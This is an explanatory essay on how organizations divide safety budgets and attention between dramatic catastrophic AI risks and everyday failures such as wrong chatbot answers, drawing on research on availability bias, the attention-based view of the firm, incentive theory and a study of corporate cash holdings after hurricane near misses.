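# How Organizations Divide Safety Effort Between Vivid and Everyday AI Risks

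## What would a sensible division of safety effort look like?

Any organization that builds or uses a hazardous technology must divide limited safety money, staff and attention among many risks. Critics often accuse organizations of giving task forces and budgets to dramatic, complicated threats while leaving simple, everyday failures unfixed. Companies that make and use artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same criticism. For them, the dramatic threats include engineered pandemics and machines that escape human control, and the everyday failures include wrong answers, leaked data and biased decisions.

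In *Probability Neglect*, an essay on fear and the law, Sunstein (2002) traced part of the problem to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Regulators who rely on it control small risks too tightly if they come easily to mind and large ones too loosely if they don't. But a catastrophe nobody has lived through may come to mind less easily than a fault everybody has encountered. Any given organization might therefore give vivid risks too much effort, the right amount or too little, and nobody can tell which without a standard for a good division.

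### Four properties that people run together

A *salient risk* draws attention because it is vivid, novel, recent or dramatic, whatever its expected harm. Expected harm is the chance of an event times the damage it would do or, for frequent events, the number of events times their average damage. A *mundane risk* is familiar, simple and widespread, and its harm comes in many small events. The two categories can overlap because salience depends on who is looking and when. For example, a mundane failure can become salient for a week because a newspaper printed a screenshot of it.

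The terms "vivid" and "everyday" combine four separate properties. Vividness is how readily people can picture the harm and feel something about it. Complexity is how many things must go wrong together, or how much expertise it takes to understand the danger. Frequency is how often the harm happens, and severity is how bad it is each time. Expected harm depends only on frequency and severity. Complexity matters indirectly, because it affects how much effort a repair takes, while vividness describes the observer's reaction to the harm.

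A vivid description alone can change how much people will pay to reduce a risk. *The Five Neglects* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students were told the risk was 1 in 100,000 and others that it was 1 in 1,000,000. When the researchers described the death unemotionally, students would pay more to remove the larger risk. When the description was gruesome, they would pay about the same for either.

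AI harms come in most combinations of the four. In *What Is AI Safety?*, a philosophical paper on what the field should include, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collect examples ranging from hate speech and privacy leaks to bioterrorism and AI systems with goals of their own. The cases below are illustrations.

| Example | Vividness | Complexity | Frequency | Severity of each event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
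| A model helps a group build a biological weapon | High | High | Very rare | Extreme |
| A shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy | Low | Low | Constant | Small |
| A chatbot insults a customer and the screenshot spreads | High | Low | Rare | Small |
| A scammer clones a relative's voice and phones for money | High | Low | Common | Large for the victim |
| A hiring model scores one group of applicants slightly too low | Low | High | Constant | Moderate |
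| An update makes a hospital's model misread decimal points in drug doses | Low | Low | Rare | Severe |

The usual criticism contrasts weapons risks with wrong answers about refund policies and leaves out other risks. That contrast doesn't account well for a misread dose, which is as mundane and simple an error as a wrong answer about refunds but can kill someone.

### Who makes the effort, and in what form

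Two kinds of organization make most of the decisions about how to divide safety effort. A *developer*, also called a lab, trains AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are developers. A *deployer* uses a model in its own products or operations, as a bank does when it puts a chatbot on its website. Some companies are both. A deployer can fix a wrong answer about refunds in its own product, but usually only the developer can change the model itself.

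Several developers publish a *frontier safety framework*, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. These frameworks are designed mostly to address catastrophic AI risk, meaning very large or irreversible harm such as mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. Judging a developer's whole safety effort by its framework alone would therefore make that effort look skewed toward catastrophic risk.

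Safety effort also includes money, staff, executive time, published research and computing power ("compute"). *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a single lab in which compute is the scarce resource. The lab must divide the same chips among serving customers, research into stronger models and safety research, so compute used for safety neither earns revenue nor advances the technology. These forms of effort are hard to convert into one another. Papers are easy to count, but a team that repairs a billing bot may never write one.

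### The next unit of effort

In the economist's model of rational choice under risk, as Berger and colleagues describe it, decision makers consider how probable each outcome is, put a value on gains and losses, handle the probabilities correctly, look at all the available alternatives, and count every cost and benefit to themselves. An organization with a fixed safety budget that followed this model would move effort between risks until the *marginal benefit*, the expected harm prevented by the next unit of effort, was the same for every risk. As long as a dollar prevents more harm on one risk than on another, moving it to the first lowers total harm without increasing spending.

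Let H₁(x₁) be the expected harm that risk 1 still causes after receiving effort x₁, and likewise for the other risks. The organization wants to minimize the sum of the H's for a given total of the x's. At the minimum, −H₁′(x₁) = −H₂′(x₂) = λ for every risk that receives any effort, where the prime marks the slope and λ is the harm that one more unit of effort would prevent. For a risk that receives no effort, even the first unit would prevent no more than λ. Viscusi makes the public-policy version of this argument in *Risk Equity*, arguing that equalizing the cost per life saved across different fields would save more lives.

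The rule splits a budget among risks, instead of putting all of it into one, because returns usually diminish. Gan's companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes, rather than measures, that safety knowledge grows at a rate proportional to ½ + ½√(s/s₀), where s is the share of compute in safety research and s₀ is the usual share. Quadrupling the usual share makes learning 1.5 times as fast, but a further unit of compute then adds half as much as it did before.

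Neither the largest risk nor the most frequent one automatically deserves the most effort. Size and frequency describe the harm that exists, but the rule is based on how much of that harm the next million dollars would remove. For an enormous risk that nobody knows how to reduce, that may be almost none.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has $1 million to spend on reducing one of two risks. Risk A is a disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening in any year and a cost of $10 billion, so its expected harm is $10 million a year. Spending the $1 million on A would cut that harm by 5%, or $0.5 million. Risk B is a fault that occurs 200,000 times a year and costs $100 each time, or $20 million a year. Spending the $1 million on B would cut its harm by 20%, or $4 million. The money should go to B, where it would prevent eight times as much harm. If the benefit lasts only a year, the work on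 A would cost more than the harm it prevents.

If A's loss rose to $1 trillion and nothing else changed, A's expected harm would be $1 billion a year. The same 5% cut would then prevent $50 million of harm a year, more than twelve times as much as the effort on B would prevent.

Someone who accepts the trillion-dollar loss can be badly wrong about the odds and still be right to put A first. At that loss, A stays ahead as long as its yearly chance is above 0.008%, or 1 in 12,500. If the chance stays at 0.1%, A stays ahead as long as the work removes more than 0.4% of the risk. The ranking depends mostly on the size of the loss, and at $80 billion the two risks come out level.

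How much the work reduces each risk can also change which one should get the money. If the company in the $10 billion version has already made the easy repairs to B, so that another million would cut it by only 2%, spending that million on B prevents $0.4 million. The money is then better spent on A, even though A is both the smaller and the rarer risk. Many commercial risk-management programs would miss this change. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) describes how widely organizations rely on formulas such as probability times impact. In the $10 billion version, that formula scores B at twice A whether the million removes 20% of B or 2%, because it has no term for what the work achieves.

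A budget of more than $1 million should usually be split between A and B. Suppose each further million spent on a risk removes the same fraction of the harm remaining from that risk. In the $10 billion version, successive millions spent on B prevent $4 million of harm, then $3.2 million, then $2.56 million and so on. The first ten million should go to B, though a company free to keep its money would stop at seven, because the eighth million prevents less harm than it costs. In the trillion-dollar version, the first fifty million should go to A. After that, about four of every five further dollars should go to A and the rest to B.

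Two complications are missing from the arithmetic. The first is whose losses count. Almost no company could pay a trillion dollars, so a company worth $50 billion that considers only its own losses would value the work on A at $2.5 million and would prefer B, assuming B's costs fall on the company. Berger and colleagues call this *external risk neglect* and point out that it is rational for the decision-maker. The outcome can therefore be bad for everyone else even if nobody's judgment is distorted.

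The other is overlap. Suppose an output filter and a round of retraining would each stop the same fifth of B's failures. Each looks excellent alone, but once the company has paid for one, the other adds almost nothing. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues more generally that when the effects of projects are uncertain and correlated, working down a priority list is inconsistent with choosing the set that reduces risk most. Overlap can also help. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that they learned from text containing such material. Cleaning up that text could therefore reduce both an everyday harm and a catastrophic one, and it would be hard to say which of them the money had gone to.

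Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rank all AI safety work by the harm it can be expected to prevent, with no automatic priority for catastrophes. This principle is the marginal rule, and it's hard to argue with. They also suspect that work on catastrophes would have no more merit than other work, but they give no figures, and the two versions of risk A show how much the ranking depends on the figures.

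### What a charge of bias has to show

To call an allocation biased, a critic needs a measure of effort, a measure of harm and an estimate of what the effort achieves. Criticism of the government's response to Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, includes all three. Builders had put homes and a school on top of a covered chemical dump, and in the 1970s the chemicals began to seep out. After heavy press coverage, the federal government moved the residents and spent huge sums on cleaning up toxic sites. Berger and colleagues call this an overreaction, citing the spending, the lack of conclusive evidence that the waste caused lasting illness, and the much greater risk reductions the money could have bought elsewhere. The second point is the weakest, because a lack of conclusive evidence of harm does not show that the waste was harmless.

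For AI developers, even measuring safety effort is difficult. In 2023, Gan notes, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of a stock of compute, the second a share of a budget, and the third a share of one week's research compute, which excludes compute used to serve customers. The denominator alone makes a large difference. In Gan's reference case, safety gets 5% of all compute, which is 9% of research compute.

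Anthropic considers its 6% figure conservative, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The figure excludes work that advances safety and capability together, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which screen a model's traffic for misuse. Safety research also tends to need less compute than training a frontier model, so a company could devote a small share of its chips but a large share of its staff to safety. Still, Anthropic tracks compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) quotes the company in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload with its chip-hours and purpose, and they argue that with extra auditing the error could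 stay near 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Their scheme mainly separates capabilities research from everything else, so an outsider would need finer categories to compare work on weapons misuse with work on wrong answers.

Everyday harm is easier to measure than catastrophic harm, because a company can count the failures that customers report and estimate what they cost. The probability of a catastrophe is a judgment, and the estimated benefit of safety work depends on it. In Gan's model, the same program of extra safety compute cuts the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points if it starts at 75% (to 51%), but by 11 points if it starts at 25% (to 14%). Gan treats these starting figures as scenarios and does not estimate them. Sunstein adds that when people can't assign probabilities at all, they might do well to focus on the worst outcome. A critic who calls that focus a bias has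 to argue that usable probabilities exist.

The estimate that critics most often lack is how much the effort achieves. Hammitt's *Improving Comparative Risk Analysis* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the staff, budget and attention it gave each environmental problem with the size of the threat. A mismatch between the two is a reason to look harder, but it doesn't establish an error, because the agency may have had no good way to reduce the larger threat. For catastrophic AI risk, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, according to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

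A company is also unlikely to be able to measure directly how much its work reduces the risk of a rare disaster. If it has 200,000 everyday failures a year, it can make a repair, count again and know within weeks whether the repair removed a fifth of them. But if it cuts the yearly risk of a disaster by 5%, from 0.1% to 0.095%, the average wait for that disaster only rises from 1,000 years to about 1,053.

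## How do organizations decide which risks get attention?

People can't work out the marginal benefit of fixing a fault they haven't noticed, and they notice only a few things at a time. The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon built his theory of organizations on this limit in the 1940s. *Attention and organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien's survey of the field, quotes his later statement that an abundance of information creates "a poverty of attention".

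In Simon's account, firms cope with limited attention by dividing the work. Each person watches a small part of the business, and decisions from higher up narrow what people lower down have to think about. This also narrows what people notice. Simon and a colleague found in 1958 that industrial executives tended to see the aspects of a situation that related to their own department.

Richard Cyert and James March added conflict to this picture in 1963. They argued that the people who make up a firm want incompatible things and usually don't agree on one consistent set of goals. Instead, the firm attends to its goals one at a time, for example by smoothing out production first and keeping customers happy later. A later study of insurance companies, which Jonaityte and Warglien also describe, suggested that firms turned to growth once they had met their profit goals. A firm like this could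 sincerely put safety first one month and its launch date first another month.

### Ocasio's three principles

The management scholar William Ocasio turned these ideas into the *attention-based view* of the firm. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997), he argued that what a firm does depends on which issues and answers its structure brings to its decision-makers. Issues are the problems, opportunities and threats that people in the firm have categories for. Answers are the responses they have ready, such as routines, projects or standard procedures.

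His first principle, focus of attention, is that decision-makers act only on the few issues and answers they have in mind. Habits are a partial exception, since an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it.

The second principle, situated attention, is that what people have in mind depends more on their situation than on their personal traits. Ocasio supports this with field experiments on littering in parks and parking garages by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered least where a single piece of litter lay on otherwise clean ground, apparently because it reminded them of the rule against littering.

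The third principle, the structural distribution of attention, is that a firm's rules, resources, job positions and influential people determine who sits in which meeting and what is on the agenda. A chief executive can influence what the board's pay committee thinks about without being a member or attending its meetings.

### One fault's path from complaint to repair

Suppose a retailer's chatbot tells customers that they have 60 days to return goods, when the policy allows 30. A few hundred customers complain, and support agents have to file each complaint, along with thousands of others, under some heading. If the menu offers "refund dispute" but not "chatbot error", these complaints get lost among the refund disputes that everybody already considers normal.

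Suppose one agent spots the pattern anyway and reports it. The report goes to the weekly customer-service review, where it is the ninth item and gets five minutes. The company also has an AI risk committee, but it meets once a quarter and works from a template about security, law and bias. Ocasio argues that details such as a meeting's place, length and agenda affect which issues come to mind and how much energy people have left to think of answers.

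Next, someone has to be responsible for fixing the fault, which may not be part of anyone's job. The service manager can give refunds but can't change the chatbot, and the engineer who can change it has the job of shipping the next version.

Even when someone is responsible for the fault, fixing it has to compete for money, and Ocasio expects firms to favor solutions they already have the resources for. This retailer has a budget for goodwill vouchers and none for auditing chatbot answers, so it sends vouchers. The vouchers reduce complaints, so the fault looks solved to managers, although the chatbot is still giving the wrong answer.

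Now suppose a customer posts a screenshot of the wrong answer and a newspaper picks it up. The press office calls the chief executive that afternoon, and by evening an engineer has been told to fix the fault. The fault and its expected harm to customers haven't changed, but the company learned of it through a different channel, and Ocasio holds that small differences of this kind can change what a firm does. A mundane risk can therefore go unfixed even though nobody judged it unimportant.

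### Why the chemical industry noticed some disasters and ignored others

Publicity doesn't always work this way. In *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) compared how much coverage four pairs of superficially similar environmental events received in *Chemical Week*, a trade magazine for the US chemical industry, and in two national newspapers. The figures are their counts of articles in the year after each event.

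| Event | *Chemical Week* | *New York Times* | *Wall Street Journal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuyahoga River fire, 1969 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Love Canal health emergency, 1978 | 10 | 35 | 0 |
| *Burmah Agate* oil spill, 1979 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | 2 | 124 | 108 |
| *Silent Spring* published, 1962 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| *The Limits to Growth* published, 1972 | 1 | 14 | 3 |
| First Earth Day, 1970 | 3 | 31 | 5 |
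| Earth Day anniversary, 1990 | 6 | 33 | 2 |

In the river fire, oily waste on a river in Cleveland, Ohio, burned for 24 minutes and damaged two railroad bridges, yet neither the trade magazine nor the national papers covered it. The city's own newspaper did, but it treated the fire as an embarrassment to Cleveland and blamed no company. At Love Canal, by contrast, reporters blamed the Hooker chemical company, which had buried the waste, from the start. Hoffman and Ocasio concluded that a novel event attracts an industry's attention only if outsiders hold the industry responsible or insiders worry about its image.

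The *Exxon Valdez* spill is an example of the second route. An Exxon subsidiary made chemicals for breaking up the oil, and *Chemical Week* wrote about whether they would work, even though nobody blamed chemical makers for the shipwreck.

Hoffman and Ocasio argue that an unresolved dispute sustains the attention that blame or worry starts. The industry happily took part in the 1990 Earth Day, and all six of the magazine's articles on it appeared within a month. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on the dangers of pesticides, drew two articles in its first month and eight more over the rest of the year. Prominent scientists were attacking an industry that thought of itself as scientific, and the dispute continued.

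This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Hoffman and Ocasio chose the eight events and drew their hypotheses from them, so the hypotheses were almost certain to fit. They used how heated each dispute was to explain the number of trade magazine articles, but they judged the heat partly by reading those articles. They also concede that they could not observe whether worry about the industry's image came before the decision to publish. Finally, articles in a trade magazine are weak evidence of how a company divides its safety budget.

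### Does the theory explain anything?

The attention-based view may only redescribe what firms do. Ocasio defines attention as both noticing and interpreting issues and focusing "time and effort" on them. If a company's effort on a risk counts as attention to it, the claim that effort follows attention is true by definition. To test the claim, researchers have to measure attention separately from the action it is supposed to cause, preferably beforehand.

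Ocasio called the theory's complexity both a virtue and a weakness. It can account for firms that adapt and for firms that don't, but its mechanisms are very general. Twenty-five years later, Brielmaier and Friesl (2022), in *The attention-based view*, reviewed 173 articles that use the theory and found the research incoherent. They compared the theory to a "passe-partout", or master key, because scholars take the parts that suit them and leave the rest. In particular, few scholars had studied the situations, such as board meetings, in which people allocate their attention.

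Brielmaier and Friesl also question whether diversity among top managers causes the effects attributed to it. Many studies report that companies with more diverse top managers attend to different things and then perform differently. But an earlier change in direction could have led a company both to hire different managers and to perform differently.

Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, including Ocasio, respond to several of these concerns in a research agenda, *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (2024). Researchers already measure attention by counting words, coding texts by hand and using software to find topics in what executives write and say. Joseph and colleagues expect large language models to capture more of the meaning. They describe a study of US banks from 2002 to 2010 that used earnings-call transcripts and the banks' loan portfolios. Banks whose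 top managers' attention was focused and consistent were more likely to respond to the mortgage crisis by breaking with past practice and reducing their exposure to real-estate loans.

The bank study avoids the circularity because it took its attention data from talk and its outcomes from loans. But it doesn't establish cause, since well-run banks might both talk more consistently and lend more carefully. Joseph and colleagues concede the general point and still want studies that identify the causal effects of attention. None of the eight articles they introduce took up their call for new methods.

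Their other reply is that an organization doesn't have a fixed quantity of attention. Each person can attend to only so much at once, but a firm can spread issues across more people and more channels. A new team working on catastrophic risks therefore takes attention away from everyday failures only if both depend on the same executives, engineers or meetings.

The attention-based view is most useful as a list of the points where an organization can lose sight of a risk. It can't predict which risks the organization will lose sight of without a theory of why one issue gets attention over another.

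### Memory, fear and contrast

Some answers come from psychology. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described the availability heuristic, thought that familiar and salient examples are easier to recall. They suggested that watching a house burn probably raises a person's estimate of the danger more than reading about a fire in the newspaper. Recent events also count for more than old ones. Sunstein cites research showing that the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and then declines steadily as the memory fades.

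Probability neglect, the subject of Sunstein's essay, is a different error, because people may know the odds and still respond mainly to how dreadful the outcome would be. Better statistics should therefore help people whose memories mislead them about the odds, but do much less to correct probability neglect.

Sunstein writes that people do respond to large differences in probability, but less than the standard economic theory predicts, especially when emotions are strong. They neglect probability less when they see what a precaution would require them to give up. He mentions a study in which frequent air travelers, who would bear the burden of extra security again and again, were willing to give up less money and time to reduce a very small risk of disaster. A budget committee similarly sees the price of every program, so it may neglect probability less than a frightened citizen does.

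The economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed a more exact account, *salience theory*, in 2012. In their model, people compare their options in each possible outcome and give extra weight to the outcome where the options differ most strikingly. One version measures the contrast between payoffs x and y as |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ), where θ is a small positive number. The decision-maker ranks the outcomes from highest to lowest contrast, multiplies the probability of the first by δ, the second by δ² and so on, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller δ means stronger distortion, and δ = 1 means none.

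Suppose a company faces a 1% chance of losing $100 million and can remove the risk for $1.2 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so on average the protection costs more than it saves. With θ = 0.1, δ = 0.7 and payoffs in millions of dollars, the contrast between buying protection and going without is 0.975 if the disaster happens and 0.923 if it doesn't, so the disaster gets more attention. Its weight rises from 1% to 1.42%, which makes the expected loss seem to be $1.42 million, and the company buys protection it shouldn't.

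But if the chance is 3% and the price is $2.5 million, protection is worth buying because the expected loss is $3 million. The contrast between paying for protection and paying nothing is now 0.962, slightly more than the 0.950 for the disaster. The disaster's weight falls to about 2.1%, so the company turns the protection down. In this model, people buy too much protection against a frightening loss when protection is cheap, and too little when its price stands out more than the loss.

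### How firefighting starves prevention

People who judge every risk correctly might still neglect some of them because of their workload and what their bosses reward. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, developed such an explanation from more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. In their model, output depends on the hours people work and how much each hour produces, which they call capability. Capability declines unless somebody maintains it, and these relationships give rise to four feedback loops.

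When output falls short of the target, managers can push people to work more hours. This is the Work Harder loop, and it closes the gap quickly, but only while people keep working the extra hours.

In the Work Smarter loop, managers respond to the same gap by having people train, repair equipment or find the causes of breakdowns. The gains last longer but arrive later. The delay is a few months for a simple process and can be several years for one as complex as product development.

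The two responses compete for the same hours. This creates the Reinvestment loop, which reinforces whichever direction a team is already going. A team that improves its process meets its targets more easily and has more time for further improvement, while one that falls behind cuts improvement work, loses capability and falls further behind.

The Shortcuts loop explains why so many teams neglect maintenance. Skipping it frees hours for production today, and the damage shows up only later. Suppose a team spends 36 hours a week on production and 4 on maintenance, and its capability falls by 2% a week without maintenance. If the team drops maintenance, output rises 11% at once. By the sixth week, output is below its starting level, and putting the four hours back would at first cut it by another 10%. Repenning and Sterman call this the *capability trap*.

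Managers often learn the wrong lesson from pressuring workers to produce more. In one of Repenning and Sterman's illustrations, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies pressure. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and quietly take the other four from training and maintenance. The manager sees a gain of six hours, concludes that the workers had been slacking, and applies more pressure next time. The company also promotes the people who rescue troubled projects. An engineer at a car company told the researchers that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened", which became the article's title, and a project leader at one of the companies admitted that he had got his own job through such rescues.

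The article's best example of a neglected repair comes from a BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, where a team stopped the plant from burning off butane. The fix took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years, but believed they had no time or resources to fix it. No spectacular threat was competing for their attention.

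Repenning and Sterman also describe companies that tried to escape the trap. The chemical company Du Pont had been spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, while its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. It taught staff about the trap with a role-playing game. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not. When the Lima refinery adopted the program, its maintenance costs first rose by 30%, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

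These figures, including the early rise in costs, fit the model, but they don't rule out other explanations. Repenning and Sterman don't report that Du Pont's plants were assigned to the program at random, so the plants that joined may have had better managers. At Lima, BP announced during the program that it would close the refinery, which gave the workers who stayed an unusually strong reason to improve it.

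### Rewarding what can be counted

Even an organization with time to spare may direct effort to the wrong risks if it pays people for measurable results. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analyzed the incentives of a worker with several duties. Their opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. Critics of such schemes fear that the teacher will drill pupils in what the test covers and neglect skills it doesn't cover, such as curiosity and clear writing.

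In the simplest version, a worker divides effort between task 1 and task 2. The employer sees only noisy measures of that effort, x₁ and x₂, and pays a wage of β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. An hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other, so the worker puts every hour into whichever task has the larger α. To get both done, the employer has to set α₁ = α₂.

That is expensive if task 2 is hard to measure. A bonus based on a noisy measure makes pay depend partly on luck, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that risk. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the compensation is ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²), where r is the worker's dislike of risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors. As σ₂² grows, the employer has to reduce α₂, and then α₁ as well, or task 2 will get no effort. If task 2 can't be measured at all, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, as long as people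 will do some work without one.

Preventing rare disasters is an extreme case. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%, as in the earlier example, a safety manager has a 97% chance of a clean record over a 30-year career whether or not she cuts that risk by a twentieth. A bonus for having no disasters would reward her about equally either way, while a bonus for meeting launch dates would reward effort within months. Under the theory, companies should keep the launch bonus small, but they don't always do so. At the American bank Wells Fargo, strong sales bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

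Measurement can also direct effort when no bonus depends on it. In a 1954 study of accounting departments in seven organizations, which Jonaityte and Warglien describe, Simon and his colleagues found that managers used the figures to decide which problems to look into as well as to track performance. Senior people got involved when a number was out of line, which can't happen for a risk that has no number.

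This makes it hard to separate incentives from limited attention. Jonaityte and Warglien describe workers who put in much of their effort just before an evaluation and slack off afterward. They may be calculating when effort is rewarded, or the approaching date may remind them of the task. Attention can also shape incentives. *Managerial Attention Allocation in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Gil and Mondria, 2008) models an employer who, by watching a task more closely, becomes less uncertain about how much effort goes into it, which makes the task easier to reward. Likewise, some risks may be hard to measure partly because nobody has tried to measure them.

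### Predictions that separate the theories

Salience and measurability both explain why an organization might neglect a serious risk, but they don't always predict neglect of the same risks. Four of the earlier AI examples show where their predictions differ.

| Example | If vividness drives attention | If measurability drives attention |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot misstates the refund policy (dull, easy to count) | Neglect | Attention |
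| A model helps a group build a biological weapon (vivid, nothing to count yet) | Attention | Neglect |
| A chatbot insults a customer and the screenshot spreads (vivid, easy to count) | Attention | Attention |
| A hiring model scores one group slightly too low (dull, hard to count) | Neglect | Neglect |

The two theories make different predictions only in the first two rows. Ignoring a slightly biased hiring model is a real failure, but both theories predict it, so it can't help us choose between them. Critics often say that AI developers work on weapons risks and neglect wrong answers, which is what salience predicts and the reverse of what measurability predicts. However, a company can count its activity even when it can't count the harm. If managers reward staff for the number of weapons tests they run, the tests will get attention whether or not they make anyone safer.

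Repenning and Sterman's model gives a third prediction, that prevention work should shrink whenever deadlines tighten and recover when people have time to spare. This should hold for vivid and dull risks alike, as long as people can postpone the work without immediate trouble.

Timing offers another test of whether salience drives attention. If it does, effort should surge after a vivid event and then decay, even though the underlying danger hasn't changed. A surge alone proves little, because a disaster is also evidence about the size of the risk. Fast decay distinguishes fading memory from learning, because a few quiet years should lower a sensible risk estimate only slightly. Suppose a company's past knowledge is equivalent to about 100 years of observation containing one disaster, so it puts the yearly risk at 1%. If a disaster then happens, a sensible estimate rises to about 2%, and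 after ten quiet years it should still be 1.8%. If the company's alarm instead halves every two years, only about 3% of the extra concern will be left by then.

Spending can also fall quickly for good reasons. A company that builds a flood wall after a flood doesn't need to build another the next year. Insurance is a better indicator of continued concern because the holder has to keep paying for it, and the earthquake figures seem to reflect fading memory more than learning. A manager who would be blamed for a disaster, but not thanked if none happened, may keep spending long after everyone else has stopped worrying, which can hide the pattern. The clearest test would be an event that frightens managers without giving them new information about their own risk, such as a hurricane that hits the next county.

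## Do recent disasters distort what organizations prepare for?

Hurricanes come close to that ideal test because chance largely determines which counties they hit. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, used them to study how American companies respond to a disaster that narrowly missed them. They could not observe managers' risk estimates directly, so they measured how much cash the companies held. Companies hold cash partly as a buffer against sudden losses, so a manager who thinks such a loss has become more likely should want to hold more.

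### What companies did after a near miss

Dessaint and Matray studied the 15 hurricanes between 1989 and 2008 that did more than $5 billion of damage, using the quarterly accounts of 11,948 companies. For each hurricane, they defined the disaster zone as every county with recorded losses, and the neighborhood as the five unharmed counties nearest to each of those. Companies in the neighborhood had been through a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Companies in the rest of the mainland were the comparison group. The researchers located each company by its headquarters because they wanted to know what its managers had seen nearby.

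They then compared the change in cash at neighborhood companies with the change at distant ones over the same quarters. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of fixed differences between companies and of events, such as a recession, that affect all companies equally.

Cash at the neighborhood companies started to rise in the quarter of the hurricane. It peaked two to three quarters later at about 1.1 percentage points of total assets above the comparison group, or about $15 million for the average company. Then it fell, and by the seventh quarter the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

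Companies' regulatory filings followed the same pattern. Few companies ever name hurricanes as a risk in these filings, but at the peak the neighborhood companies were 62% more likely than usual to do so, and two years after the storm they were back to normal. Neighborhood companies that mentioned hurricanes raised their cash about three times as much as those that didn't.

Companies reacted less as they gained experience. Their response to a second near miss was about a tenth smaller than to the first, and they showed no detectable response from the third onward. Large companies also reacted less than small ones, which Dessaint and Matray attribute to easier borrowing, less dependence on local markets and more collective decision-making. They measured collective decision-making by counting the word "committee" in company filings.

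### How big was the mistake?

Companies hit by a hurricane lost about $14 million of market value on average. A neighborhood company had about a 6% chance of being hit each year, or 9% counting smaller hurricanes, so its expected yearly loss was $0.8 million to $1.3 million. Dessaint and Matray reason that a manager should pay about $1 million to insure against such a loss, and that setting aside $15 million would make sense only if the hit were certain.

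This comparison seems too harsh, because a company still owns its cash reserve but doesn't get an insurance premium back. The cost of the reserve is the return the company gives up by holding cash. According to Dessaint and Matray's figures, these companies earned 0.4% a year on cash when Treasury bills paid 4.1%. On the average increase over the first year, $11 million, the lost return is about $0.4 million before tax, which is less than the expected loss.

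The better evidence of a mistake is that the managers raised their cash holdings after the hurricane and later lowered them, although the danger stayed the same. If the extra cash was prudent in the spring after the hurricane, it was also prudent the year before and two years later. Shareholders seem to have regarded it as waste. An extra dollar of cash normally added 72 cents to a company's market value, but it added 29 cents less at neighborhood companies after a hurricane. The average neighborhood company lost about $3.2 million in value as a result.

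Extra cash helps a company survive a flood but doesn't keep the water out, and the study doesn't cover whether these companies also took safety measures such as moving their servers upstairs or rehearsing an evacuation. There is also no sign that managers took the money from protection against other risks. Investment didn't fall detectably. The companies paid out slightly less of their profits as dividends, but the cut was too small to explain the extra cash. Dessaint and Matray think it plausible that managers also made small adjustments to every other source of cash.

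### Could the managers have been learning?

The managers Dessaint and Matray studied held more cash after seeing a hurricane, then dropped all of the increase in 21 months. Holding more cash could be reasonable for managers who had underestimated hurricanes, but Dessaint and Matray calculate that the increase should then fade much more slowly. Managers who started from an estimated risk of 6% a year, give or take 3 percentage points, and revised it sensibly would need more than eight years without a hurricane to drop half of the increase.

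Managers who had never thought about hurricanes would have had more to learn, but once they knew about the danger, they would have had no reason to return to their earlier cash holdings. Counties near a strike were also no more likely than usual to suffer one in the following two years, so a nearby hurricane was not a sign that another was coming. AI incidents are harder to interpret, because one company's failure can reveal a real weakness in another company's similar system.

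Managers respond less after repeated near misses, which seems to be another kind of learning. They may have learned that a near miss means little, which would be an improvement. But they may also have stopped worrying about hurricanes altogether, and Dessaint and Matray concede that they can't tell how experienced companies treat the risk in quiet years.

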